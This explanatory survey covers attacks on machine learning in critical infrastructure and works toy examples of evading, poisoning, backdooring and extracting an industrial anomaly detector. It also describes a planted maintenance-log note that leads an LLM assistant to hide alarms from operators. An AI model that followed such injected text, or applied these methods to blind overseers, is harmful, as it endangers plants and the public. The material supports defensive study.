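# Threats to machine learning in critical infrastructure and how they are analysed

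## Machine learning in critical infrastructure and what counts as an attack on it

Power grids, water works, hospitals, railways and telephone networks all use machine learning, which is software that learns from past data how to make predictions or decisions, rather than following rules written by an engineer. The result of this learning is a model, and an attacker can target the model itself, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from or altering the readings it receives in operation. The model then gives a wrong answer while the rest of the plant runs as before. In an office, a wrong answer may cost money or leak a secret, but in a water works it can leave a valve in the wrong position.

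Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the auditor of the US Congress. They include energy, water, transport, health care, communications, dams, chemical plants and farming. Private companies own and run many of these systems, and the sectors depend on one another. NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example in its 2023 guide to industrial security, in which a power company loses the microwave radio network it uses to monitor its grid. Without monitoring, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout, which can then stop refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

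### Control loops, controllers and control rooms

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of offices. Its basic unit is the control loop. In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, in this case a valve, makes the correction, the level changes, and the sensor measures again. Such loops repeat every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others.

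The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that stores the instructions for one machine or one stage of a process. At remote sites, a remote terminal unit (RTU) often does similar work. The supervisory systems above these are of two main types. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) gathers readings from equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline or a power grid, and shows them in a control centre. A distributed control system (DCS) coordinates the many controllers of a single site, such as a refinery or a treatment works. Operators watch and adjust the process through screens, and a database called a historian stores past readings.

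Operators of a large network know its condition almost entirely from its measurements, which the control centre in NIST's example of a SCADA system collects every 5 or 60 seconds. Anyone who can falsify the measurements can therefore mislead operators and cause models to produce wrong outputs. Good OT design allows operators to reduce automation. NIST describes doing this in stages, from normal operation to an emergency mode in which operators do more of the work, and then to manual operation with no automation. The harm from a wrong model output depends largely on how far and how fast a given plant can actually make that change.

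OT was also once isolated, with its own protocols and specialised hardware. It now runs on ordinary computers and networks and connects to company offices, which makes it easier to manage but also easier to reach from outside.

### Where the models sit

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which divides it into levels, from the physical equipment up to the company's business systems. The uses in the table below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies, together representing seven countries.

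| Purdue level | What is there | A use of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Readings that later serve to train models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and RTUs | A small pre-trained model inside the controller that spots anomalies on the spot |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Early detection of faulty equipment, with an alert to the operator |
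| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management systems | Prediction of when a machine will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Language models and software agents that streamline office and engineering work |

The entry for level 0 mostly describes supplying data to a model rather than using one. This matters because readings pass to the levels above, so an attacker who controls a sensor can affect every model that depends on it, at any level, without accessing the computers that run the models.

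According to CISA, predictive models are typically found at levels 0 to 3, and large language models (LLMs), which generate text in reply to text, at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This places LLMs closest to the internet and furthest from the physical equipment. In practice the separation is less clear, because some manufacturers now build AI into OT devices, and these functions may need an internet connection. The Purdue scheme also fits some sectors badly. For example, a program that reads X-ray images in a hospital or steers a vehicle has no obvious level.

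### What the models do and what a wrong output changes

Sorting the models by task is more useful than sorting them by level, because a model's task determines what happens physically when its output is wrong.

Forecasting is the most familiar use of machine learning in critical infrastructure. A grid operator needs to predict tomorrow's electricity demand to decide which power stations should be ready, because supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. If the forecast is too low, too little generation will be ready, and the operator must call on reserves or, in a bad case, disconnect customers. If it is too high, power stations burn fuel unnecessarily. Meters record the actual demand, so the error becomes clear within hours, and an experienced operator may notice earlier that the forecast looks odd for the season. But by the time the error is found, it may be too late for a slow-starting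 power station to help.

An anomaly detector learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. It does not control equipment itself, but a missed alarm lets another problem, such as a leaking pipe or an intruder's commands, continue until a fixed alarm limit, a second instrument or a worker on site reveals it. False alarms also do harm. CISA warns that they can cause needless shutdowns and distract operators into further mistakes. A detector that makes one decision a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of them will produce about 525 false alarms a year. In a plant with one real incident a year, an operator who has learned to ignore the alarms will be right more than 99% of the time. An attacker may benefit from this by causing more false alarms, without having to defeat the detector.

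Perception covers models that interpret images and similar signals, such as those from a driverless train's camera or a hospital scanner. In a vehicle, the model may miss an obstacle and fail to trigger the brakes, or detect one that isn't there and cause hard braking in traffic. There is a second or two to catch such a mistake using radar or a human driver, while a radiologist can look at a scan again.

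The fourth job, less well known outside engineering, is approximating the solution to an optimisation problem that grid operators solve repeatedly. They choose the output *g* of every generator to minimise the total cost *C(g)*, while keeping generation equal to demand plus losses and the flow on each line within its limit. The solution, *g\*(d)*, depends on the demand *d*. Computing it exactly takes time, and operators may want it for thousands of possible situations. Engineers can instead solve many cases in advance and train a neural network on the pairs of *d* and *g\*(d)*, so that it gives an approximate answer almost at once.

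A wrong answer here is a set of generator outputs that costs too much or overloads a line, which heats up and sags until protective equipment disconnects it. A proposed schedule is much easier to check than to find. A conventional program can test it against the network's equations and reject it if any line would exceed its limit. But if an attacker has falsified the demand measurements, the check uses the same false figures and may approve a schedule that is unsafe for the real grid.

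Large language models (LLMs) advise operators and, more recently, have begun to take actions themselves. An LLM might summarise a set of alarms and recommend closing a valve, but the valve doesn't move until a person agrees. The safeguard is then the operator's judgement, which depends on their skill and their access to evidence other than the model's summary. CISA points out that heavy reliance on AI can erode that skill. An LLM agent can call tools and take actions, so its commands may reach the equipment before anyone has read them. The remaining safeguards are the limits engineers built around the agent, such as tool permissions, a required approval, or a controller that refuses values outside a safe range. CISA and its partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

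### Attacks on models, attacks made with AI, and plain failures

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) divides AI risks to critical infrastructure into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. Public discussion tends to conflate these risks, though they have little in common besides AI. GAO traces the categories to guidance that CISA, which is part of DHS, issued in December 2023. DHS kept them in its voluntary framework for infrastructure owners, which Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) covers.

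NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a warning issued by five US agencies in August 2026, describes unidentified actors using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against a widely used family of controllers. The agencies judged that the actors were probably still scouting and preparing for later disruption. AI had sharply cut the skill and time needed to write such scripts. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, cites Brian Proctor, an industrial security specialist, who expects such a campaign to end with a physical process in a condition that nobody in the control room can see. The attack was made with AI, but its target is an ordinary PLC, and the scripts would work just as well in a plant that had never used machine learning.

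Drift is the standard example of a failure without an attacker. A model learns from a plant's data, and then the company replaces a pump or changes the production process. The new readings no longer resemble the training data, so the model performs worse.

An attack on a model requires an adversary, who acts through what the model has learned or the inputs it receives. For example, if the same pump is failing, an intruder could adjust a few of the vibration and temperature readings slightly so that the anomaly detector scores the whole set as normal. The pump then keeps running until it breaks. This may look exactly like drift to the maintenance crew, and it can be hard to tell the two apart afterwards.

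The distinction between faults and attacks still matters because an attacker can choose the model's inputs. If a detector errs on one input in ten thousand and faults occur at random, the plant may run for years before a fault coincides with an error that does damage. An attacker searches for inputs that cause errors, supplies them when they will do the most harm, and repeats whichever one worked. A model's accuracy on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence of its security.

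An intruder who switches off the server running a model disables the model, but any other program on that server would stop too. NIST (2025), in its classification of attacks on machine learning, leaves such cases to traditional cybersecurity and covers only attacks that exploit the learning itself. Real intrusions often combine both kinds of attack, since an attacker may need a conventional break-in to reach the sensor or the training data.

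### Threat models

Whether a model is vulnerable depends on who is attacking it and with what means. Researchers state their assumptions about this in a threat model. The four parts of a threat model are what the attacker wants, knows, can reach, and can change.

NIST distinguishes three goals an attacker may have: making the model unavailable, making it give wrong outputs of the attacker's choosing, or extracting private information about the model or its training data. In infrastructure, wrong outputs are usually the most direct physical danger, but an unavailable model can also be dangerous if operators depend on it.

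Access to a model is separate from the ability to change parts of the system, though NIST treats both as capabilities. A contractor who can send inputs to a model and see its outputs may have no control over the live sensor readings. A thief with a laptop at an unguarded pumping station may be able to alter one sensor but not see the model's output. Other attackers might control part of the training data, the model's parameters or the source code of its training software.

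In the pump example, the intruder adds an alteration *δ* to the true readings *x*, and the attack succeeds if the detector *f* classifies the result as normal, so that *f(x + δ)* = "normal". The intruder's goal determines which output counts as success. The intruder's ability to change readings determines which alterations are allowed. For example, the intruder might be able to alter only three sensors out of fifty, each by no more than 2%, because a larger jump would trip a conventional alarm. Access determines whether the intruder can test alterations on the real detector, and knowledge determines how much of *f* the intruder can work out by analysis. Relaxing any one of these assumptions may make an impossible attack easy, so two experiments on the same detector can correctly report very different success rates.

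Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal design and training data. This is a strong assumption, but NIST explains that it tests a system against the worst case and shows whether a defence still works when the attacker knows about it. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's design or training, but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters.

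NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that a system offers its normal users. That is plausible for a model sold over the internet, but less obvious for an anomaly detector deep inside a treatment plant, which has no public interface and may raise an alarm at each failed attempt. An attacker might still learn about the detector by buying the same product from the same vendor, or by stealing the plant's historian data and training a similar model to practise on without setting off alarms. For many industrial models, it is probably realistic to assume a gray-box attacker, who knows the process well but the model only partly.

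## The classes of attack, defined and told apart

Unlike a threat model, which describes the attacker, a taxonomy classifies attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), first separates predictive AI from generative AI. Predictive AI outputs a number or a category, as a load forecaster or an anomaly detector does, while generative AI produces text or images. Within each kind, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by whether they occur during training, when the model learns from data, or deployment, when it works on new inputs. NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the March 2025 edition was still current in December 2026.

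| Class | Stage | What the attacker needs | A consequence in infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Control over some of the model's inputs | A detector stays silent during sabotage |
| Poisoning | Training or retraining | Control over part of the training data or over the model's parameters | A forecaster errs until someone retrains it on clean data |
| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Influence over training and a way to present the trigger | A detector that passed its acceptance tests misses one chosen fault |
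| Model extraction | Deployment | Answers from the model, or physical signals from its hardware | The attacker rehearses on a copy, away from the plant's alarms |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Usually answers from the model | An outsider learns that a patient's record was in a hospital's training data |
| Prompt injection | Deployment | Control over text that a language model reads | An operator gets bad advice, or an agent sends a wrong command |
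| Supply-chain compromise | Before the buyer installs the model | Access to a supplier of data, models or software | The same flaw reaches every plant that bought the product |
| Attack on availability | Training or deployment | Training data, answers from the model, or text it reads | The model responds too late, or so badly that operators switch it off |

These classes overlap because evasion and poisoning are defined by the attacker's method, availability by the goal, and supply chain by the route. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, list model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model's parameters directly, under availability, integrity and supply chain.

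*Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks by the damage they cause instead. It treats losses of integrity and availability as one class, which covers malfunctions and exhausted computing resources, and losses of confidentiality as the other. This suits a plant quite well, since a wrong output and a missing output can both stop a pump. But an engineer deciding what to protect also needs to know how an attack is carried out, because securing the training archive does not protect a sensor cable.

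### A detector with one factor

A hypothetical detector shows how the classes of attack differ. It monitors a water pipe using one pressure sensor and one flow sensor. It has learned from past data that pressure is normally 2 times flow, in the plant's units, and it raises an alarm if the measured pressure differs from this prediction by more than 3.

On a normal day the flow is 10 and the pressure is 20, so the error is 0. Then an intruder partly closes a valve, and the flow drops to 7 while the pressure stays at 20. The detector predicts a pressure of 14, so the error is 6 and the alarm sounds.

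### Evasion

In evasion, the attacker changes the model's input while the model is in use. The intruder wants the alarm to stop while the valve stays where it is. Researchers write this as a constrained optimisation, a search for the best value of something within fixed limits:

minimise ‖*δ*‖, subject to

*f(x + δ)* = "normal",

*δᵢ* = 0 for every sensor *i* outside *C*,

*x + δ* ∈ *R*.

The attacker adds an alteration *δ* to the true readings *x* to fool the detector *f*. In the pump example, *x* is a pressure of 20 and a flow of 7. The change to sensor *i* is *δᵢ*, and the size of the whole alteration is ‖*δ*‖, often calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *C* is the set of sensors the attacker controls, and *R* is the set of readings the plant could physically produce. The symbol ∈ means "belongs to".

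If *δ₁* is the change to the pressure reading and *δ₂* the change to the flow reading, the new error is 6 + *δ₁* − 2*δ₂*. The alarm stops once this falls to 3. Lowering the pressure reading by 3 is enough, because 17 − 14 = 3. Raising the flow reading by 1.5 also works, because the detector then predicts 17 and receives 20. The flow reading needs only half the change because the detector multiplies it by 2. An attacker who controls both sensors can make a slightly smaller total change by lowering the pressure reading by 0.6 and raising the flow reading by 1.2, which has a Euclidean size of about 1.34.

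The figures 1 and −2 make up the gradient, which measures how strongly the error responds to each reading. Anyone with a large neural network's parameters can compute its gradient, although nobody could find it by inspection. A common white-box method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step in the most effective direction and brings the result back within the permitted limits.

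An attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters can estimate the gradient by sending the model many slightly different inputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to an online service. But sending 1,000 to a detector that takes one reading a minute would take almost 17 hours, and many of them would set off the alarm.

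For this reason Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, assume that a black-box attacker cannot query the detector at all. Their targets are neural networks that compress the readings, rebuild them from the compressed form, and raise an alarm if the rebuilt values differ too much from the originals. The attacker looks for the *δ* that minimises

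(1/*n*) Σ (*x̂ᵢ* − (*xᵢ* + *δᵢ*))²,

where *n* is the number of readings, *x̂ᵢ* is the rebuilt value of reading *i*, and Σ adds up the squared differences over all readings. This is the detector's own measure of error. An attacker with the same aim in the pipe example would lower the pressure reading by 6, to 14, and bring the error to 0. Sensor noise could then hardly push it back over 3, although a fixed alarm limit or an alert operator is more likely to catch a jump of 6 than a jump of 3.

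### Why an attack on a substitute can work on the real model

An attacker who cannot query the detector can gather data like the plant's, train a substitute model on it, work out a white-box attack on the substitute and then use the result on the detector. An attack that also works on the detector is said to transfer.

Suppose the intruder uses old records from a similar pipe to fit a substitute model, which has a factor of 1.9 instead of 2 and the same threshold. The substitute's error is 20 − 13.3 = 6.7, so the intruder lowers the pressure reading by 3.7, to 16.3, to bring that error down to the threshold. The real detector predicts 14, finds an error of 2.3 and raises no alarm. With a substitute factor of 2.1, the intruder would lower the reading by only 2.3, and the real detector's error of 3.7 would trigger the alarm. Lowering the reading by one more unit would prevent this, so a careful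 attacker adds a margin in case the substitute is inaccurate.

For small changes, the effect of a transferred attack is roughly

gain ≈ *ε* × ‖*g*‖ × cos *φ*.

The gain is how far the attack moves the real model's output towards the one the attacker wants. The size of the alteration is *ε*, and ‖*g*‖ is the size of the real model's gradient, which measures how sharply the model responds to changes in its inputs. The angle between the real model's gradient and the substitute's is *φ*. When the two gradients point the same way, cos *φ* is 1 and the attack loses nothing in transfer, and when they are at right angles, cos *φ* is 0. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) also identifies gradient alignment and the size of the target model's gradient as the conditions for transfer, in both evasion and poisoning. It adds that attacks often transfer better from a smoother, simpler substitute,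 because its gradient depends less on accidents in its training data.

In the pipe example the two gradients are only about one degree apart. Two detectors trained on the same kind of plant must reproduce the same physics, so their gradients are likely to align. Keeping a model secret is therefore weaker protection than it seems, especially where the data are public. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who has never seen the operator's model or training set but has a similar dataset. Li, Yang and colleagues note that organisations commonly publish or share temperature records used for load forecasting, as well as traffic and flood data.

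### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning corrupts the training data or the training process, so that the learned model is wrong. It is a two-level problem because the attacker chooses the data, and the training program then chooses the model:

choose *P* to maximise *W(θ\*)*,

where *θ\** is the *θ* that minimises *L(D ∪ P, θ)*.

*D* is the clean training data, *P* is the set of false records, and *D ∪ P* is the two combined. The model's parameters are *θ*, and *L* is the training loss, the total error that training is meant to reduce. Training on the combined data produces the parameters *θ\**. *W* measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker, for example by its error on separate test data.

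*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) calls the training step the inner optimisation. The attacker has to work out how each added record will change the trained model, a problem that generally has no exact solution. The pipe detector is a regression model, which predicts a number rather than a category. Research on poisoning dealt with classification until *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) introduced the first attacks on regression.

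For the one-factor detector the inner level does have an exact solution. Suppose the plant fits the factor *w* by least squares, which picks the value with the smallest total squared error. Then

*w* = Σ*pq* / Σ*q²*,

where *p* and *q* are the pressure and flow in each record. A hundred clean records, all with flow 10 and pressure 20, give a factor of 2. The intruder wants 2.5, because the detector would then predict 17.5 at a flow of 7, and the real pressure of 20 would leave an error of 2.5 and no alarm.

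Adding 100 false records with flow 10 and pressure 30 produces that factor. Adding 25 with flow 20 and pressure 60 has the same effect, because the formula squares the flow and so gives more weight to records with high flow. The outer level's task is to find such records, but they are also easier to notice, particularly if the plant has never run at a flow of 20. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses an outer level with several objectives. The attack starts from copies of genuine training records and adjusts them in batches, and the altered copies replace clean records rather than being added to the dataset.

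The shifted factor has a drawback for the intruder, because a healthy pipe with flow 7 and pressure 14 now has an error of 3.5 and sets off the alarm. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "availability poisoning" for attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, and they note that routine accuracy checks usually reveal them. Targeted poisoning changes the output for only a few chosen inputs, which is possible in a neural network with thousands of parameters but not in a model with a single factor. According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), both levels become minimisations in targeted poisoning, as the attacker looks for the data that minimise the trained model's error measured against the attacker's chosen answer.

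An attacker's most likely opportunity in a plant is retraining. Operators retrain industrial detectors on recent data because equipment wears and processes drift. An attacker who controls a sensor during that period can feed in false readings that resemble a later attack, and the detector then learns them as part of normal operation. The attacker doesn't need to label anything, since whoever prepares the archive will treat the whole period as normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) finds that most earlier work on adversarial machine learning in these systems concerned evasion rather than this kind of attack.

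A backdoor is a form of poisoning that leaves the model working normally except when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. The attacker usually needs to control both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use. Vassilev and colleagues say this is true of no other attack in the literature on predictive AI. Suppose the plant replaces its one-factor detector with a neural network that also takes in the pump's temperature. The attacker adds training records, labelled as normal, in which the temperature follows an odd pattern and the pressure and flow don't match. The network learns to accept any mismatch when that pattern appears. It works properly the rest of the time, and acceptance tests are unlikely to include the pattern. Kawamoto and colleagues warn that operators may discover such a threat only after it has done damage.

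An attacker can also poison a model without altering the central data. In federated learning, several organisations train one model by sending parameter updates to a server, which combines them. Water companies might do this to share a detector without sharing their records. One compromised company can then send harmful updates that affect the detector they all use.

### Extraction and membership inference

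In model extraction, an attacker reconstructs a model's behaviour or parameters from its outputs. Suppose the pipe detector displays its predicted pressure, and the attacker knows that it multiplies the flow by a fixed factor. The attacker can then work out the factor from a single reading. For example, a flow of 7 and a prediction of 14 give a factor of 2. The attacker would still have to search for the threshold.

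Suppose the intruder sees only whether the alarm sounds, but can feed in any readings, perhaps on an identical unit bought from the same vendor. With the flow held at 10, the alarm starts when the pressure rises above 23 or falls below 17. The intruder can find either edge to within 0.1 in about eight tries by halving a range of 20 units each time. The midpoint is 20, so the factor is 20/10 = 2, and the distance from the midpoint to either edge is 3. With these two numbers, the intruder knows everything about the detector and can work out the smallest evasion in advance.

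Large models are much harder to extract. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even finding a model with identical behaviour is computationally prohibitive. But an attacker rarely needs an identical copy, since a good approximation can serve as the substitute for a transfer attack. The attacker can build one from queries chosen to be as informative as possible, or from side channels, such as the electromagnetic signals a chip gives off as it computes. An attacker beside a small controller at an unguarded site may find it easier to measure the chip than to query the model.

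A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Models usually fit the records they trained on more closely than new ones, so the simplest attack measures the model's error on the record and guesses "member" if the error is below a chosen limit. A large network may retain a good deal of information about a single record, while a detector with one factor retains almost none.

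In a hospital, membership inference can be a serious harm in itself, since membership in a study of a rare disease reveals a diagnosis. The physical risk elsewhere is less direct. For example, an attacker who learns that a detector never trained on a plant's start-up phase can better guess when its output is least reliable. Vassilev and colleagues also describe property inference, which recovers facts about the training data as a whole, and data reconstruction, which recovers the records themselves.

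### Prompt injection

Prompt injection places instructions in text that an LLM reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. The pipe detector can't be attacked this way because it takes in only numbers, but an LLM assistant that reads maintenance notes, manuals and emails might summarise the detector's alarms for the operator. The intruder could plant a note in the maintenance log that tells the assistant to leave this pipe out of its summaries. The operator might then never hear that the detector had correctly reported an error of 6.

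This works because LLMs have no separate channel for commands. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that an agent keeps its developer's instructions, its user's request and the results from its tools in a single body of text. Separators mark the parts, but the model processes them as one sequence, and nothing forces it to give untrusted text less authority. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands hidden in data.

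In direct injection the attacker is the person using the model, whereas in indirect injection the attacker writes text that the model later retrieves while working for someone else. Indirect injection matters more in a control room, where the user is normally an operator and therefore the victim. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 20 involve indirect injection and 28 assume no access to the model's internals. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth attacker goal, misuse, in which users bypass a model's restrictions to obtain forbidden content. Misuse has little bearing on the control of equipment.

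A false statement can have the same effect as an instruction. Suppose the planted note records only that the pressure sensor is out for calibration. Any sensible assistant would then discount the alarm, even though the note contains no instruction to do so. Wang and colleagues call tasks in which an agent has to act on what it finds "context-dependent", and argue that many defences and tests overlook them. A filter that removes instructions would miss this note, and an agent that ignored every note would be useless for maintenance.

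### Supply chains and availability

A supply-chain compromise affects a model before the buyer receives it. This class includes poisoned datasets and pre-trained models with backdoors, but not malicious code in an ordinary installer.

If a vendor's update changed the pipe detector's factor to 2.5, the owner could see the change and object, but in a model with millions of parameters, no single number would reveal a harmful change. Backdoors can also survive fine-tuning, the further training a buyer does on its own data, so a company that adapts a general model to its plant may unknowingly keep the supplier's backdoor.

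Attacks on availability aim to deprive operators of a useful model. One kind, the energy-latency or sponge attack, exhausts the model's computing resources with inputs that take unusually long to process. An answer that takes a minute is useless to a control system that needs one within a second. The pipe detector does one multiplication and one comparison for every reading, so an attacker cannot slow it this way. An LLM's working time depends on how much it reads and writes, so an injected instruction can delay its answer to the operator by starting it on a long task first.

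An attacker can also make a model useless while it keeps running on time. Raising the pressure reading of a healthy pipe by 4 every night causes false alarms that operators learn to ignore. The method is the same as in evasion, but the attacker changes the reading in the opposite direction.

### What physical laws change

Researchers developed many of these methods on images. In a typical attack on an image classifier, the attacker knows every pixel and can change any of them, and no physical law determines a pixel's value from those of its neighbours. Li et al. and Erba et al. both argue that such methods do not carry over directly to industrial plants.

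Sensor readings depend on one another. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, three meters measure electric current where a line splits in two, so the first reading must equal the sum of the other two. If an attacker adds 5 to one branch, the main line's reading must also rise by 5, or a routine check will reject the data. For laws of this linear kind the condition is

*ΦΔ* = 0,

where *Δ* is the list of changes to the compromised sensors and *Φ* is a table of coefficients with one row for each law. The row for the current meters is (1, −1, −1), so the change to the main line, minus the changes to the two branches, must equal zero. Li and colleagues' method follows the gradient for the readings that the attacker may choose freely and calculates the others from the laws.

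Some laws set limits rather than exact values. In a second example, water flows from a main pipe into two metered branches, and the main pipe's reading must be larger than the sum of the branch readings. Real systems also tolerate some noise, so an attacker can deviate slightly even from an exact law.

An attacker may not need the plant's drawings to find these laws. Erba and colleagues' black-box attacker eavesdrops on normal operation and trains a neural network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. Li and colleagues object that such a network learns the laws only approximately and that its output may still break them. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) looks for fixed combinations of readings that barely change during normal operation and uses them as constraints. For the pipe, the combination is pressure minus 2 times flow. The detector checks this same combination,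 so an attacker who keeps it strictly normal also evades the detector.

Researchers have not settled whether physical laws help the defender more than the attacker. These laws rule out many alterations. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes detectors that compare sensors over time and space and reject changes that ignore the links between them. But it criticizes existing studies for using physics to improve attacks without measuring how far a strict conservation law narrows the attacker's options. A law can expose an attacker only where the plant has meters to check it. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit in which rules of this kind, mined from data, flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 physical attacks on a water testbed.

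The attacker can usually reach only some of the sensors, and these form the set *C*. If a second flow meter on the same pipe is out of reach, raising the first flow reading to 8.5 will contradict the second, which still shows 7, so the attacker is left with only the pressure sensor to alter.

The intruder may not even know the flow. Li and colleagues therefore look for one alteration that works across many plausible values of the unseen readings. If the flow must lie between 6.5 and 7.5, any pressure reading from 12 to 16 keeps the alarm off. If the flow could be anywhere from 4 to 11, no single pressure reading will do so for every possible flow. The intruder also has less time than someone altering a photograph, because the alteration must be ready before the sensors report again, an interval that Erba and colleagues put at milliseconds for some systems.

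The intruder must also disguise the attack without undoing the physical damage. Reopening the valve would silence the alarm, but it would also end the sabotage. The same constraint applies when the false readings themselves do the harm, as in false data injection against a power grid's state estimation. Moving those readings back towards the true values would fool the detector but achieve nothing. Li and colleagues therefore measure the size of the false data as well as the detector's accuracy.

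Control loops complicate this further, because a controller that acts on the falsified pressure of 17 may speed up the pump and raise the true pressure, changing the state the intruder was trying to hide. Erba and colleagues avoid this problem by placing their attacker between the PLCs and the SCADA system, so the controllers still receive true readings and only the SCADA system gets false ones.

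### Hard cases

Under NIST's rule, an attack must exploit the learning itself. One test is whether the attacker would need a different alteration if the plant switched models. Shifting the flow reading by 1.5 qualifies because the size of the shift depends on the factor of 2 and the threshold of 3.

A replayed recording may fool a detector without exploiting a weakness in its model. Suppose the intruder records the pipe at a busy hour, with flow 12 and pressure 24, and plays both readings back while closing the valve. The error is 0, and the detector classifies its input correctly because the readings do describe a healthy pipe. The same recording would fool any other model, a fixed alarm limit or an experienced operator. The attack meets the simple definition of evasion, since the input has changed and the output is wrong about the pipe's current state, but the weakness lies in the unprotected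 sensor signals. Authenticating those signals would help, but retraining the detector would not.

A partial replay, by contrast, can set off the alarm. If the intruder replays only the pressure, the detector compares 24 with a prediction of 14 and the error grows to 10. If the intruder replays only the flow, the detector compares 20 with a prediction of 24, and the alarm still sounds. Erba and colleagues found that replay increased the number of alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings. *PIA* (2026) describes a capable attacker as one who replays or offsets some readings so that each stays within its normal range. If the attacker also chooses the offsets so that the readings fit the relationships the detector has learned between them, the attack is evasion in the full sense.

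In satellite-navigation spoofing, a transmitter imitates the satellites' signals, and a receiver calculates a false position or time. This is an attack on a signal, because the receiver uses geometry rather than a learned model. The false result may still mislead a model that relies on it. Power grids, for instance, use satellite time to stamp measurements of the voltage's phase angle, and at 60 cycles a second an error of one millisecond shifts the angle by 21.6 degrees. The spoofing becomes evasion if the attacker designs the false signal to fool a model. For example, a vehicle whose software has learned to compare satellite position with camera images might reject a sudden jump of 500 metres but accept a slow drift tuned to stay within its tolerance.

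An attacker can change a model's input through timing alone, even when every value is true. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) studies detectors that group network messages into time windows and calculate statistics for each window, which the model takes as input. The attacker slightly advances or delays malicious messages so that some fall into a neighbouring window, which changes the statistics but not the messages' contents. This fits the definition of evasion. By the stricter test, though, it is closer to an attack on the software that prepares the data, because the attacker sends the model no queries, needs no substitute model, and exploits the window boundaries rather than anything the model has learned.

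An altered weather feed can fall into different classes of attack, depending on how the attacker chose the alteration and how the data is later used. Suppose a grid's load forecaster receives a temperature that is 5 degrees too high on a summer day and predicts heavy demand for air conditioning. This is ordinary data tampering, because the forecaster responds correctly to the false temperature and a formula written by an engineer would make the same mistake. It is evasion if the attacker first trains a substitute model on published temperature records and uses it to find the hours at which a barely visible change moves the forecast most. If the company retrains the forecaster months later on its archive, which pairs the false temperatures with the true demand, the same alteration becomes poisoning, whether or not the attacker intended it.

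## What mathematical analysis can prove about attacks

Mathematical analysis can sometimes prove that an attack succeeds on every system of a certain form, or that no attack within stated limits can succeed, whereas an experiment can show only that one attack worked on one system. The best-known result of this kind concerns an attack that defeats software used in the electricity grid, though that software contains no machine learning.

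### False data that fit a false state

A grid operator has many meters, all slightly inaccurate, and needs one consistent picture of the network. State estimation provides it by computing the most likely condition of the network from the measurements. The state *x* is a list of *n* numbers, such as the voltage angles at the grid's buses, which are the nodes where lines, generators and customers connect. In a common simplified model, the *m* meter readings *z* depend on the state through

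*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *e* is the meters' error and *H* is a table of coefficients that follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The estimator chooses the state *x̂* that fits the readings best by least squares. A second step, bad-data detection, computes the residual, which is the part of the readings that the estimated state leaves unexplained, and raises an alarm if

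‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖ > *τ*.

Engineers designed this test for faulty meters. They later added methods for groups of faulty meters whose errors reinforce one another, but those methods used the same residual to decide whether anything was wrong. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this leaves a gap which no choice of *τ* can close. The attacker picks any error *c* for the estimated state and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. Because the estimator is linear, its answer moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

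(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

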